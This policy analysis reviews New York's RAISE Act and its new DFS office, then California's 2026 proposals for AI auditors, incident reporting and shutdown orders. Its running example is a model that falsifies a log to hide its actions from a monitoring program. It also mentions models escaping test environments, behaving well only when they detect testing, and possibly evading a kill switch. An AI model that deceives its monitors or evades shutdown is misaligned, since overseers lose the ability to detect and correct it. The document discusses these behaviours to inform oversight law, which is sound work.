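Both houses passed the original RAISE Act on 12 June 2025, according to Plural Policy's *S 6953*. It covered developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing power to train frontier models. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) required each of them to publish a redacted safety and security protocol and send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the Division of Homeland Security and Emergency Services. The state could then ask for a fuller copy, in which the developer could redact only what federal law required.

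Developers had to report safety incidents to the same two bodies within 72 hours. The list of incidents included the theft of model weights, a critical failure of technical controls, and a model acting on its own in a way no user had requested. The event had to show an increased risk of "critical harm", meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage, even if nobody had been hurt. The Hugging Face attack would fit that list much better than the final one, though the state would still have needed evidence of the increased risk.

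The bill also prohibited the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and the attorney general could ask a court for an order enforcing the ban. But the bill let neither agency write rules or charge fees, and it created no office to oversee AI developers regularly.

### The agreement with Hochul

The Legislature delivered the bill to Hochul on 9 December 2025, and she signed it ten days later. In a memorandum quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected that the bill imposed "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity". In her announcement, reproduced in EIN Presswire's *Setting a Standard for AI Transparency and Safety*, she also said that building on California's law would create a "unified benchmark" while the federal government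 failed to act. Tech:NYC (2025), a technology industry group, welcomed the alignment because it made expectations clearer for companies operating in several states.

MultiState says the DFS office replaced the attorney general as the recipient of reports to align New York's law with California's. That explains why lawmakers removed the attorney general, but not why they chose DFS. California had just chosen its emergency agency to receive reports, and New York's bill already named the equivalent agency alongside the attorney general. Lawmakers could have matched California more closely by only deleting the attorney general.

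Kaitlin Asrow, the acting superintendent of DFS, gave a partial explanation in the announcement. She said the department had been a leader in writing rules for the responsible use of AI by financial companies. Supervising a bank that uses AI is different from supervising the company that built the model, but this earlier work meant that DFS already had staff who wrote technology rules. The law firm Alston & Bird described the change as a significant expansion of the department's authority, since DFS would now oversee large AI developers outside finance.

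| Subject | Bill passed in June 2025 | Final act |
|---|---|---|
| Recipient of reports | Attorney general and Division of Homeland Security and Emergency Services | DFS office |
| Safety plan | Developer publishes a redacted copy and shows the state a fuller one on request | Developer publishes it, and DFS may consider requiring a copy |
| Theft of model weights | Developer reports it if it shows a greater risk of critical harm | Developer reports it only if it causes death or injury |
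| Model that poses an unreasonable risk | Developer may not release it | No prohibition |
| Court orders | Attorney general may seek them | No provision |
| Highest penalties | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Registration and charges | None | Large developers register and pay |
| Power to write rules | None | DFS office |

Under the agreement, the state gave up its strongest powers over a dangerous model in return for an office that could deal with developers all year. Assemblymember Bores still called the result the strongest AI transparency law in the country. Hochul announced that the new office would "assess large frontier developers", but in the final text DFS assesses developers only in the financial sense, by charging them for the cost of running the law.

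The New York State Senate approved the chapter amendment 58 to 1 on 28 January 2026, according to its records. The Assembly approved it on 11 March, and Hochul signed it on 27 March. The original act was due to take effect on 19 March, 90 days after its signing. The attorney general and the emergency agency were therefore apparently the legal recipients for eight days, until the amendment moved the start to 1 January 2027.

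### Registration and ownership

A large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York unless it has filed a disclosure statement with the DFS office and paid its share of the office's costs. The final text from the New York State Senate sets no safety test for the statement and does not authorize the office to refuse one because a model is dangerous. Although the requirement resembles a license, a developer that completes the form truthfully and pays may operate.

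The statement must list the company's principal address, its New York offices and every name under which it does business. It must also name three contacts. The first is responsible for receiving inquiries from the office and other government bodies, though the act does not explicitly require that contact to answer them.

The ownership rules depend on whether the developer, or its ultimate parent, is a private company. A private company must list everyone who beneficially owns 5% or more of the developer, or did in the previous five years. Beneficial owners are the people or entities that really hold the stake, even if the shares are in another name. A publicly traded company lists only owners of 50% or more, and most such companies have none. An investor with 12% of a private AI laboratory would appear in its filing, but could be absent from the next one if the laboratory went public. This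 gap matters less because federal securities rules already require most large shareholders of public companies to identify themselves.

The developer must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if ownership of the frontier model changes or anything in the statement changes materially.

Registration could be more useful than the act's list of contents suggests, because the statement must contain "all the information required by the office", in whatever form the office chooses. DFS could perhaps use this clause to ask which frontier models a company has trained, or which of them its own staff use before release. A developer might argue that the clause covers only corporate details like those the act lists, and the text is unclear on this point.

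The office must publish the names of the developers that have filed, without their contact details. The act does not tell it to leave out their owners. Outsiders will be able to see whether a well-known company is missing from the list. Smaller frontier developers must report incidents but do not register, so outsiders will not be able to tell whether any are missing, and the office itself may not know who all of them are.

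### Who pays for the office

DFS will divide the cost of administering the act among the large frontier developers. The charge covers direct and indirect costs, so it can include the salaries of the AI staff and a share of what the department spends on lawyers, computer systems and office space. DFS funds its supervision of banks and insurers in much the same way.

The act calls the charges "pro rata shares" but does not specify what they are proportional to. If the office cost $6 million a year and six companies registered, equal shares would be $1 million each. If DFS instead divided the cost in proportion to revenue, a company with half of the group's revenue would owe $3 million, and the smallest might owe very little. With so few companies, the formula could affect what each owes more than the size of the office does.

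The act doesn't cap the total developers pay, so DFS can hire expensive specialists without asking taxpayers to fund them. Developers could still object to costs they considered excessive. The act appropriates no money, and developers don't have to pay until it takes effect in January 2027, so DFS had to prepare for it with other funds.

### Incident reports within 72 hours

Every frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to the office within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred, or of learning enough facts to support a reasonable belief that one has. The act makes no exception for weekends, so a developer that had those facts at 5 p.m. on a Friday would have to report by 5 p.m. on Monday.

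The words "reasonable belief" limit how long a developer can investigate before it reports. In the earlier example of the model that falsified a log to hide its actions from a monitoring program, a single strange entry found on Monday might not be enough to support a reasonable belief. If engineers established on Wednesday that the model had changed the log to avoid the monitor, the company could not wait another month for a complete account of the cause. It could still argue that it had no reason to believe the deception showed a materially increased catastrophic risk, which the definition requires.

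As in California, a developer has 24 hours to warn a suitable authority, such as the police, if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. That authority need not be DFS, but Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains that the developer must still report to the office within 72 hours. DFS could therefore learn of an emergency almost three days after the police do, unless the police tell it sooner.

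The office must provide a way for developers and the public to submit reports. Reports must contain the same four short items that California requires, and, as in California, later amendments are optional.

After reviewing a report, the office may send it to other governmental entities. It can weigh the severity of the incident, any continuing danger and the need for coordination, and it must consider sending the report to the attorney general. The act does not limit recipients to New York's own agencies, so on an ordinary reading the office could send a report to California or the federal government. The reports remain exempt from New York's public-records law after the office shares them.

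### Summaries of internal risk

A large developer needs the office's agreement to send its internal-use risk summaries on a schedule other than every three months. The office could refuse, for example, if a developer wanted to report once a year while its staff started using a new model every few months.

DFS has already issued guidance with quarterly deadlines, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*. Fixed dates would make a missing summary easy to spot, and if all the companies file at the same time, a reviewer can compare their summaries. How much the reviewer learns will depend on how long and detailed the summaries are, and the act doesn't set a minimum for either.

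The office may share both the summaries and the incident reports, and it must consider sending them to the attorney general where appropriate. The attorney general could therefore receive a warning about a model before any incident happens.

The confidentiality clause for these summaries appears to contain a drafting mistake. It exempts reports of internal risk made under section 1421 of the act, but the duty to send the summaries is in section 1422. A court would probably apply the clause to the summaries anyway, as evidently intended, because another part of the act requires the office to receive them in confidence. Until the Legislature corrects the reference, though, someone seeking a summary could argue that the clause doesn't cover it.

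### The power to write rules

The office may adopt regulations as needed to implement the act. The act also lets it "consider" further reporting or publication requirements if it determines they would help safety and transparency. The act's examples are information about what happened after a critical safety incident, the sharing of plans and protocols, and the delivery of frontier AI frameworks to the office.

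Davis Wright Tremaine calls this authority broad. The better reading is that the office may impose new requirements, though a developer could argue that the word "consider" only lets the office think about them. The examples appear in a section headed "rulemaking authority" and would have little purpose if the office could do nothing after considering them.

The office could fill many of the gaps in the incident form with a modest rule requiring the model's name, the date the developer discovered the problem, and the steps it took in response. The rule could also require a second report after the developer finished its investigation. For the falsified log, that report might include a copy of the original log, the results of tests for similar behavior, and an explanation of how the developer knows its correction worked.

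It is less clear whether a rule could cover events outside the definition of a critical safety incident. If DFS wanted developers to report every escape from a test environment, including those that hurt nobody, it could argue that this was an additional requirement for safety information. Developers would answer that an agency cannot restore events that the Legislature removed from the bill when it adopted California's narrower definition, and a court might have to decide.

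All the examples concern information. Nothing in the act suggests that the office could use a rule to set a safety standard for models, test them on a company's premises or order a shutdown.

The office also lacks an express power to demand documents or testimony in a particular case. DFS has such powers over the companies it supervises under the banking, insurance and financial services laws, but the RAISE Act is part of the General Business Law and does not extend those powers to AI developers. If a company gave an evasive answer about a log, the office could refer the matter to the attorney general or write a rule requiring better answers from every developer in the future.

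### Federal standards and the annual report

Like Cal OES, the DFS office may accept an equivalent or stricter federal reporting standard in place of the state's. A developer that chose the federal standard in New York would still have to send the office a copy of each incident report at the same time as it sent the report to federal authorities, but the reports' timing and contents would follow the federal rules.

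The office must produce an annual report starting on 1 January 2028, a year after the law takes effect. The report will contain anonymized totals for the incidents the office has reviewed, anything else the office thinks relevant to the safety of frontier models, and any changes to the act that it recommends. The office can use these recommendations to tell legislators each year if a definition is too narrow or if it cannot get the information it needs.

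The report goes to the governor, the majority and minority leaders of both houses, and the senior members of two technology committees. WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines*, which summarizes an announcement by Hochul, describes the report as public. However, the act requires the office only to send it to those officials, not to publish it.

### Penalties from DFS and from the courts

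The office can impose penalties itself only for registration and payment violations, and only after giving the company notice and a hearing. For any other violation, the attorney general has to sue.

| Violation by a large developer | Who acts | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Has no current disclosure statement | DFS office | $1,000 a day |
| Does not correct false information in the statement | DFS office | $1,000 a day |
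| Does not pay its share of the costs | DFS office | An amount equal to the sum owed |
| Does not publish or send a required document | Attorney general, in court | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for each later violation |
| Does not report an incident | Attorney general, in court | The same |
| Makes a prohibited false statement or breaks its own framework | Attorney general, in court | The same |

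The daily penalty is small compared with what a court could impose. A company that ignored registration for a year would owe $365,000, and the total would take almost three years to reach the $1 million that a court could impose for a first violation. A company could face both, because the act describes the office's penalties as additional to any others. Wiley reads the act as also allowing a lawsuit over a missing disclosure statement.

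A company might also try to exploit careless wording in the penalty clause, which applies to anyone who operates a "large frontier model". The act never defines that term, which presumably means a frontier model that belongs to a large frontier developer.

The act forbids developers from operating without registering but does not specify how the state could stop them. The attorney general may be able to use other laws, since the act leaves existing remedies in place. California's lawsuit against OpenAI shows that a state can seek a court order under general business law. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reports that in November 2026 a state spokesperson declined to explain how New York would act against a developer that failed to register.

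### DIGIT and its first employee

Hochul announced the office's name, the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), in her State of the State address on 13 January 2026, before the Legislature had approved the amendment that created it. Ogletree Deakins, a law firm, reported that DIGIT would oversee digital safety and technology governance, which is much broader than frontier AI. The RAISE Act requires an office only for its own administration. If DIGIT also takes on other subjects, such as AI-generated images or companies that sell personal data, its total staff will not show how many people are reading developers' reports.

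The office's first full-time employee is Marc Gilman, whose appointment Governor Hochul announced on 21 September. His title is deputy director for the RAISE Act. *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (Spangler, 2026) names no director above him. Gilman was head of compliance at Theta Lake, a California company that works on AI security. He is a technology lawyer and teaches compliance at Fordham Law School.

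That background suits much of the work DIGIT had to do in 2026, including forms, guidance, registration and probably rules. A compliance lawyer would also know how companies write documents that satisfy a law while disclosing little. Gilman's published biography does not mention testing frontier models. He would need colleagues or advisers who had done such testing to judge whether a developer's explanation of the falsified log was technically sound.

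WRFA reported that DFS employees with expertise in technology regulation, cybersecurity and AI were already working on the law, and that more full-time staff would join DIGIT in the following weeks and months. Its account of the announcement didn't include the number of new staff. The Office of Information Technology Services and the Division of Homeland Security and Emergency Services were also helping with the preparations. The December agreement had reassigned the reports from that division to the new office, but the division may be useful again if an AI incident endangers hospitals or power supplies.

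### The November portal

DIGIT opened registration in November, as Hochul had promised. The Paypers gives the registration deadline as 1 January 2027, the day the law takes effect. In September, Infobae's *Multas de hasta USD 3 millones y reportes en 72 horas* (2026) had wrongly described registration as compulsory from November.

The National Law Review reported that the RAISE Portal was working and that DFS had issued guidance for companies. Guidance is faster to produce and easier to change than a regulation, which is useful in the first year of a new system. But it is a weaker basis for a penalty if it goes beyond what the act requires. This should be little trouble for the quarterly deadlines, since the act already sets a three-month interval and the guidance mainly turns it into dates.

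A working portal shows that DIGIT can receive a company's name, owners and contacts. It is weaker evidence that DIGIT can handle incident reports, which will arrive without warning and may require someone to read a technical account over a weekend.

New York Attorney General James was preparing at the same time, and in September her office publicized a portal where technology workers can report dangerous and possibly illegal AI development. Workers could disclose facts that a company omits from its report to DIGIT, such as the day its engineers first understood what a model had done. That information would go to the attorney general. The act specifies when DIGIT should consider sharing documents with her, but it does not require her to share anything with DIGIT.

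### Scientists at Binghamton

On 10 November Hochul also created a source of technical expertise outside DFS, the New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research at Binghamton University, part of the State University of New York. More than 80 scientists from around the state will contribute, according to Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models*. CBS News' *Gov. Hochul establishes New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research* (2026) reported that the scientists will examine whether AI systems are secure, can be manipulated, produce dangerous results or compromise privacy.

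Diario Libre's *Nueva York abre un centro para analizar los riesgos y la seguridad* (2026) names two computer scientists as the center's interim directors, Greg Morrisett, the dean of Cornell Tech, and Jeannette Wing, who leads research at Columbia University. The center will use the computers of Empire AI, a university consortium with about $340 million in public money and $160 million in private money. The Paypers reports that the center itself has $55 million in donations and capital.

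The center will help DIGIT review the safety frameworks that companies publish. This help is probably the most important part of the office's technical capacity, because it is hard to judge a framework without knowing which tests a competent developer would run. If a company wrote that it checks its models for deception, a scientist could ask whether the check would catch a model that behaves well only when it detects that it is being tested.

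But Engadget points out that the center can study only what companies disclose publicly. The deceptive model in the running example might exist only inside its developer's offices, where the scientists could not test it. DIGIT would hold the confidential incident report, but it is unclear whether DIGIT could share it with the scientists. The act allows DIGIT to share reports with governmental entities. Binghamton may qualify because it is a state university, but Columbia is private. DIGIT must also restrict the summaries of internal risk to personnel authorized to know the information.

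DFS could perhaps solve this by employing some of the scientists part-time or appointing them as advisers under a duty of confidentiality. It would also have to check for conflicts of interest, since academics in the field often receive grants, computing power or consulting fees from the companies whose frameworks they would review.

### DFS's record in virtual currency and cybersecurity

DFS has built supervision for a new technology before. In 2015 it introduced a license for companies that hold, exchange or transmit virtual currency for New Yorkers, years before most other states had comparable rules. Its cybersecurity regulation, which took effect in 2017, requires the banks, insurers and other financial companies DFS supervises to maintain a security program, confirm their compliance every year and notify the department of certain incidents within 72 hours.

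The cybersecurity regulation is the closer precedent. DFS has years of practice receiving urgent reports from companies that would prefer not to make them, and deciding which ones need a call the same day. Staff who do this work will recognize a report that is technically complete but contains almost no useful information. They will be less familiar with the central question about a deceptive model, which is whether it would deceive its developer again.

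DFS also has much more leverage over a bank than it will have over an AI developer. It can examine a bank's records and ultimately threaten to take away its permission to do business. Under the RAISE Act, DFS has nothing further to withhold from a developer that has filed its statement and paid its share.

The virtual currency license shows the risk of delay. Companies complained that applications were slow and expensive, and some stopped serving New Yorkers instead of applying. In testimony to the Legislature, the Department of Financial Services acknowledged "extensive backlogs" in each of its divisions. Its leadership responded by tracking every filing more than 60 days old, and in one year the banking and insurance divisions cleared more than 11,000 filings. The department was also replacing its separate systems with a single portal for the companies it regulates.

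This testimony supports both a criticism of DFS, which let thousands of filings grow old, and a defense, since the department then counted them, cleared many and told the Legislature. A backlog of registrations would do less damage under the RAISE Act than it did in licensing, because developers file a statement and do not wait for approval. A backlog of incident reports would be far more serious. The act requires a company to report within three days but gives the office no deadline for reading the reports.

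### What 2027 will test

Nobody knows yet how many developers will register, how DFS will divide the costs among them, or what a typical risk summary will contain. The 72-hour incident reporting duty also has no track record. If DIGIT receives no incident reports in the first six months, that could mean no qualifying incident occurred or developers decided their incidents did not qualify. DIGIT would have trouble telling which, and an early rule requiring developers to explain borderline decisions would help.

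The law might also face a court challenge. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the creation of a task force to contest state AI laws that conflict with his policy of minimal regulation, and in September 2026 a White House official told Newsday that the most restrictive states "should not dictate national AI policy". The RAISE Act has a severability clause, so if a court struck down one part, the rest would survive. But if the court struck down the charge on developers, for instance, DIGIT would need money from the state's ordinary budget.

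Hochul may add to the office's work before its first year ends. In September she said the state could consider requiring a "kill switch", a means of isolating or shutting down an advanced model that is out of control. Wilson (2026), in *AI regulation will be a key topic in State of the State*, reported on 24 November that she planned to return to AI regulation in her next annual address. Under a shutdown requirement, engineers with access to the model would need to check that the switch worked on a model that might evade it. The present act does not give DIGIT that access.

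## California's 2026 plans for stronger agency powers

On 9 September 2026 Newsom signed two laws that put GovOps in charge of private AI auditors' oversight. Nine days later, after the Hugging Face attack and similar incidents, he ordered GovOps to carry out both laws sooner and to recommend stronger ones. The agency's recommendations, released on 18 November, would give state officials two powers that SB 53 gives no agency: setting safety standards for AI developers and ordering a company to shut down a dangerous model.

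### SB 813 and independent verification organizations

SB 813, by Senator Jerry McNerney, creates a state credential for auditors with proven skill in assessing the risks of AI systems. An auditor with this credential is called an independent verification organization, or verifier for short, and can be a company, a nonprofit, an academic institution or an individual.

The final text, which appears in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives GovOps until 1 January 2028 to decide how auditors apply, which ones qualify and when they lose the credential. GovOps must consider whether an applicant can assess AI risks, has staff with enough technical skill, manages conflicts of interest and stays independent of the companies it assesses. An auditor may charge those companies market rates, but its fee cannot depend on the result. GovOps must also write a procedure for suspending auditors over problems such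 as false statements, poor cybersecurity or missing records.

To do this well, GovOps will need to understand AI testing. SB 813 offers some help through working groups that must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The engineers know which tests are informative, but their employers may become the verifiers' customers and might prefer lenient criteria. The groups only advise, so GovOps can reject a weak proposal if its staff can tell that it is weak.

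SB 813 does not require developers to hire a verifier, but doing so may help them in court. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* suggests that courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor, but says the phrase's exact meaning is unclear.

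Each verifier must send GovOps and the Legislature an annual report on its methods and changes to its governance and funding. The report does not have to include what the verifier found at any particular company. If a verifier discovered the running example's falsified log during a voluntary audit, SB 813 would not require the verifier to tell GovOps or Cal OES.

### The commission that legislators dropped

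SB 813 was originally more ambitious. According to the version history in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the attorney general would have approved private bodies to certify AI models. Courts would have presumed that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care, unless an injured person proved otherwise.

The January 2026 version replaced that plan with a California AI Standards and Safety Commission inside GovOps, according to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813*. The commission could have given state agencies technical advice on AI and charged verifiers fees to cover its costs.

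By June the commission had moved to the Business and Consumer Services Agency and lost its power to charge fees. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) lists seven members:

- two representatives of businesses that develop or deploy AI, one large and one small
- an academic with experience in AI safety research
- a representative of civil society
- a representative of workers
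- the president of the state accountancy board
- the attorney general

This commission would have published two sets of standards. Auditors would have used the first to check whether an AI system met state law's minimum requirements, and the second to identify systems that went well beyond them.

The final law omits the specialist commission proposed in an earlier version of the bill, which might have written state safety standards for AI models. GovOps must consider existing standards when it writes its criteria for verifiers, but it does not have to write safety standards for models. The Senate accepted this version by 37 votes to none on 30 August. Less than three months later, GovOps was recommending state safety standards.

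### AB 1405 and the registry of auditors

AB 1405, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, covers a wider group of auditors than SB 813, whose credential is optional. From 1 January 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" in California without registering with GovOps. An audit is covered if it examines the internal controls or processes a company needs for its AI system to comply with state law.

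Auditors must describe their services and procedures to GovOps and keep their audit reports for at least ten years, according to Mondaq. They may not review their own earlier work or assign anyone who was responsible for the subject of the audit at the audited company in the past 12 months. For example, an engineer who ran safety testing at an AI developer until June could not audit that testing the following January.

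The auditor gives the finished report to the company it audited. The report must cover the results, the limits of the audit, and the steps needed to fix any deficiencies.

GovOps may adopt regulations, investigate suspected violations, remove an auditor from the registry and refer the case to the attorney general, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). The public will be able to report misconduct on the agency's website. Licensed accountants can follow some of their profession's rules instead, and the state accountancy board investigates complaints against them.

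These investigative powers are stronger than those Cal OES has under SB 53, but GovOps can use them only on auditors. If a developer hid the original log from a registered auditor, AB 1405 would let GovOps ask whether the auditor had done its job properly, but not penalize the developer.

### The cost to GovOps

GovOps expected AB 1405 to cost between $5 million and $10 million a year, according to the Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025). Even the lower figure is about eight times the $618,000 a year that Newsom requested for Cal OES's work on SB 53. The estimate was for the July 2025 version of the bill, so the final law may cost more or less.

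Auditors' annual fees will go into a dedicated fund, which GovOps can spend once the Legislature appropriates the money. An early version of the bill capped fees at the reasonable cost of running the program, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1405*. If 50 auditors split a cost of $5 million a year equally, each would pay $100,000. That is a small expense for a large accounting firm but might keep a university laboratory or small nonprofit out of the market.

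GovOps has to build the registry before auditors can pay fees to join it, so it will probably need general tax money at first.

SB 813 includes no fee or appropriation. Unless the Legislature provides money separately, GovOps will have to run the working groups, write the criteria and review applications with its existing budget.

### Executive Order N-9-26

The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26*, which Newsom signed on 18 September, shortened the deadlines for both laws. The Government Operations Agency (GovOps) also has an older task, a plan for the public computing cluster CalCompute, which is due at the start of 2027, according to its *Report Section 11546.8 of the Government Code*.

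| GovOps's task | Deadline in the statute | Deadline in the order |
|---|---|---|
| Recommend changes to AI safety laws | None | 16 November 2026 |
| Deliver the CalCompute plan | 1 January 2027 | None |
| Publish the criteria and procedures for verifiers | 1 January 2028 | 1 May 2027 |
| Open the auditor registry | 1 January 2029 | 1 December 2027 |

The order brings the criteria for verifiers forward by eight months and the registry by 13 months. One passage in Mondaq gives May 2027 for the registry, but the order gives December. The ban on unregistered audits still begins in 2029. The order sets no date for approving the first verifier and adds no staff or money for the faster schedule.

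Nobody can sue to enforce the order, because Newsom included the usual clause that it creates no legal rights. If GovOps missed the May deadline, it would have to answer to Newsom's successor, Xavier Becerra.

For the recommendations, Newsom asked GovOps to consult Cal OES and national experts on whether four changes were technically feasible and likely to work:

- placing verifiers inside the laboratories of large frontier developers for periodic audits
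- having verifiers check developers' safety frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments
- requiring a "kill switch" for frontier models, with a verifier regularly confirming that it works
- expanding the definition of a critical safety incident to include a range of losses of control, such as those that companies had recently disclosed

The first three depend on verifiers that California had not yet approved, which helps explain why Newsom paired the request with an earlier deadline for SB 813.

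CalMatters called the order a "change of tune" because SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, had also included outside audits and a shutdown requirement. His veto message mainly criticized how the bill selected models, so the reversal is smaller than it looks. But SB 53, which he signed a year later, included neither the audits nor the shutdown requirement.

### The report of 18 November

GovOps titled its report *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) names four outside experts who advised the agency:

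- Jason Goldman, a former Google and Twitter product leader and the first White House chief digital officer
- Gillian Hadfield, a Johns Hopkins professor who works on AI alignment and on legal and regulatory systems for AI
- Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy
- Rob Reich, a Stanford professor and former senior adviser to the U.S. AI Safety Institute

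Their published biographies show the most experience in public policy and governance. None describes a career spent testing frontier models for dangerous abilities, a skill that several of the proposals would require of state staff or verifiers.

The table compares the main proposals with current law. The governor's announcement assigns the new powers to "the state" as a whole, so the last column lists the agency whose current work is closest to each proposal.

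| Proposal | Current law | Agency with the closest role |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline safety standards | Large frontier developers write their own frameworks | GovOps, which writes criteria for verifiers |
| Independent testing during training, development and deployment | Voluntary | GovOps, which will approve verifiers |
| Reports on more kinds of incident, within 48 hours | Four kinds, within 15 days | Cal OES, which receives the reports |
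| Emergency shutdown orders | SB 53 does not provide for them | None |
| Limits on AI that builds its own successors | None | None |
| Whistleblower protection for contractors and former employees | Certain employees | Attorney general, who receives their reports |

None of these proposals comes with staff or money yet. A state agency's report cannot create positions, and only the Legislature can appropriate funds. Neither the governor's announcement nor CalMatters' same-day coverage mentions a budget for the agencies that would do the work.

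CalMatters lists one new source of revenue, a surcharge on the fees that AI companies pay their auditors. The money would go to CalCompute, a cluster meant to give more people access to computing power for AI, and not to the officials who would have to act on the auditors' findings. If companies spent $50 million a year on audits, a 10% surcharge would raise $5 million for CalCompute.

### State standards and licensed verifiers

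Under SB 53, a developer writes its own safety framework and must follow it, so a weak framework creates few obligations. Under the proposal, state officials would set minimum standards, with reference to national and international ones. The governor's announcement applies this minimum to "all AI companies", a much larger group than the few large frontier developers that must write frameworks now. A bill would have to define "AI company" carefully, because the ordinary meaning includes a startup that adds a chatbot to a shopping website.

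Verifiers would test models against these standards. GovOps recommends that the state license verifiers and revoke the licenses of those that lose their independence or lack technical skill. This would make the optional credential in SB 813 more like a professional license.

It also wants the state to consider assigning verifiers to companies. Today a developer would choose and pay its own verifier, and could replace one that asked awkward questions. Rif Saurous of the evaluation nonprofit METR told a state Senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI laboratories because they want to keep working with them. State assignment would remove much of that pressure. But officials would need to know which verifiers could competently test which models, and would share the blame if they chose badly.

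In the running example, a verifier working inside the company could examine the original log, repeat the test that produced it and question the engineers. Cal OES can do none of this under SB 53. The state would benefit only if the new law also required the verifier to send its findings to officials, including the details that the company removes from public documents.

### Incident reports within 48 hours

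Under the proposal, a developer that discovered the falsified log on 1 March would have until 3 March to report it, instead of 16 March. California's deadline would become shorter than New York's 72 hours, though New York's can start once the developer reasonably believes an incident has occurred, while California's starts only on discovery.

The wider definition could matter more than the faster deadline. If it covered every loss of control, including those that injured nobody, Cal OES could have received more than 80 reports from OpenAI alone, based on the count in California's lawsuit. Some of those reports would probably describe trivial escapes, and others might be early warnings that the present law misses. Cal OES would have to tell them apart, and the governor's budget request gave it two positions for this work.

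### Emergency shutdown orders

Companies would have the first responsibility for shutting down a dangerous model. They would write a containment protocol, have it independently verified and show that they could carry it out. According to CalMatters, state officials could order a shutdown if a company refused to contain a system that had gone wrong.

Shutdown powers have been controversial in California before. Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, listed the shutdown requirement among the features of SB 1047 that drew criticism, along with new liability for developers and identity checks on cloud computing customers. They praised SB 53 for taking a lighter approach. The 2026 proposal would go further than SB 1047 in letting state officials order a shutdown themselves. Under SB 1047, the attorney general would have had to ask a judge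 for the order.

Speed is the main argument for giving officials this power. If a model were attacking hospital networks, even a few hours spent preparing a court case could lead to deaths. But a mistaken order could do damage, since businesses and public services may rely on the model. Legislators would have to decide how much evidence an order requires, how soon a court could review it, and which agency would investigate before the company could restart the model.

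Even a justified order would not stop copies of a model that thieves have taken or the public has downloaded, because a developer can stop only the copies running on its own servers. Such an order would have been useful against agents like those in the July attack, which OpenAI was running itself, but only if state officials had learned of them before Hugging Face ended the intrusion.

### Limits on AI that builds its successors

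The governor's office defines recursive self-improvement as an AI model designing its own successor without human input. Each model could then produce a better one faster than people could check the results. GovOps recommends giving the state authority to cap the development and use of such systems.

The report also calls for developers to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development, which could give officials the measurement they need for a cap. If a company's share of computing power used this way rose from 5% to 40% in a year, for example, officials would know to ask what its models were doing. The figure would be less useful for judging danger, because a company might use a lot of computing power for routine experiments that people supervise closely.

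The cap would apply only once recursive self-improvement begins, which the governor defines as the point when humans no longer contribute. By then it may be late to intervene. Disclosure rules could cover the long period before that, when AI does a growing share of the research under human direction.

Charlie Bullock of the policy organization LawAI, a supporter of this proposal, said the report included a ban on recursive self-improvement, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). The governor's announcement instead refers to a power to impose a cap, which officials might never use.

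### The Carnegie Endowment's advice

Eight days before GovOps released its report, the Carnegie Endowment published *Trust but Verify*, a guide to implementing SB 53. Several contributors have close links to the state's work. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar helped lead the 2025 working group behind SB 53 and has since joined Anthropic. Michael Chen worked on the guide while at the University of Oxford and now works at Cal OES.

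Chen's move is one of the few public signs that Cal OES has recruited someone with a background in frontier AI policy. The Carnegie report does not give his position, so it is unclear whether he reviews submissions under SB 53.

For each part of SB 53, Ziosi and the other contributors to the guide explain why it matters, how the statute handles it and which trade-offs officials face in carrying it out. They think early decisions, such as how much detail to expect in a safety framework, will shape California's practice for years. A framework of general promises is easy for a company to follow but hard for anyone to check, and a very detailed one can go out of date within months as testing methods improve.

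On state capacity, they mainly argue that California should build up its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem", meaning the people and organizations able to test models and judge the results. They also want the government to receive enough information about serious incidents and to prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. GovOps made proposals on all three subjects the following week.

The two reports differ more on who should decide what counts as safe. The Carnegie contributors defend letting companies design their own safety practices, as SB 53 does, whereas GovOps wants the state to set the minimum. These positions are compatible if the state's standards specify results, such as being able to stop a model within minutes, and leave the method to the developer, but they conflict if the state prescribes particular tests that may soon be obsolete.

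Ziosi describes SB 53 as empowering government bodies to verify what companies claim. That overstates the law, which does not let Cal OES demand documents beyond those listed in the statute. The November proposals would bring California much closer to that description, mainly by giving verifiers the access that Cal OES lacks.

### Objections and replies

Technology trade associations opposed both of the September laws. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405* lists TechCA among that bill's opponents and Oakland Privacy and Transparency Coalition.ai among its supporters. Bauer-Kahan responded that the state "cannot expect industry to simply grade its own homework", as quoted in CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*.

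A more technical objection is that nobody yet knows which standards to use. Anthropic made a version of this argument in 2024, when it expected the law to require outside testing eventually but thought industry, government and academics should try out different methods first. By June 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had concluded that the dangers were "clearly here". The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes his proposal to regulate frontier models somewhat as the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft, with mandatory testing and the power to block or reverse a release.

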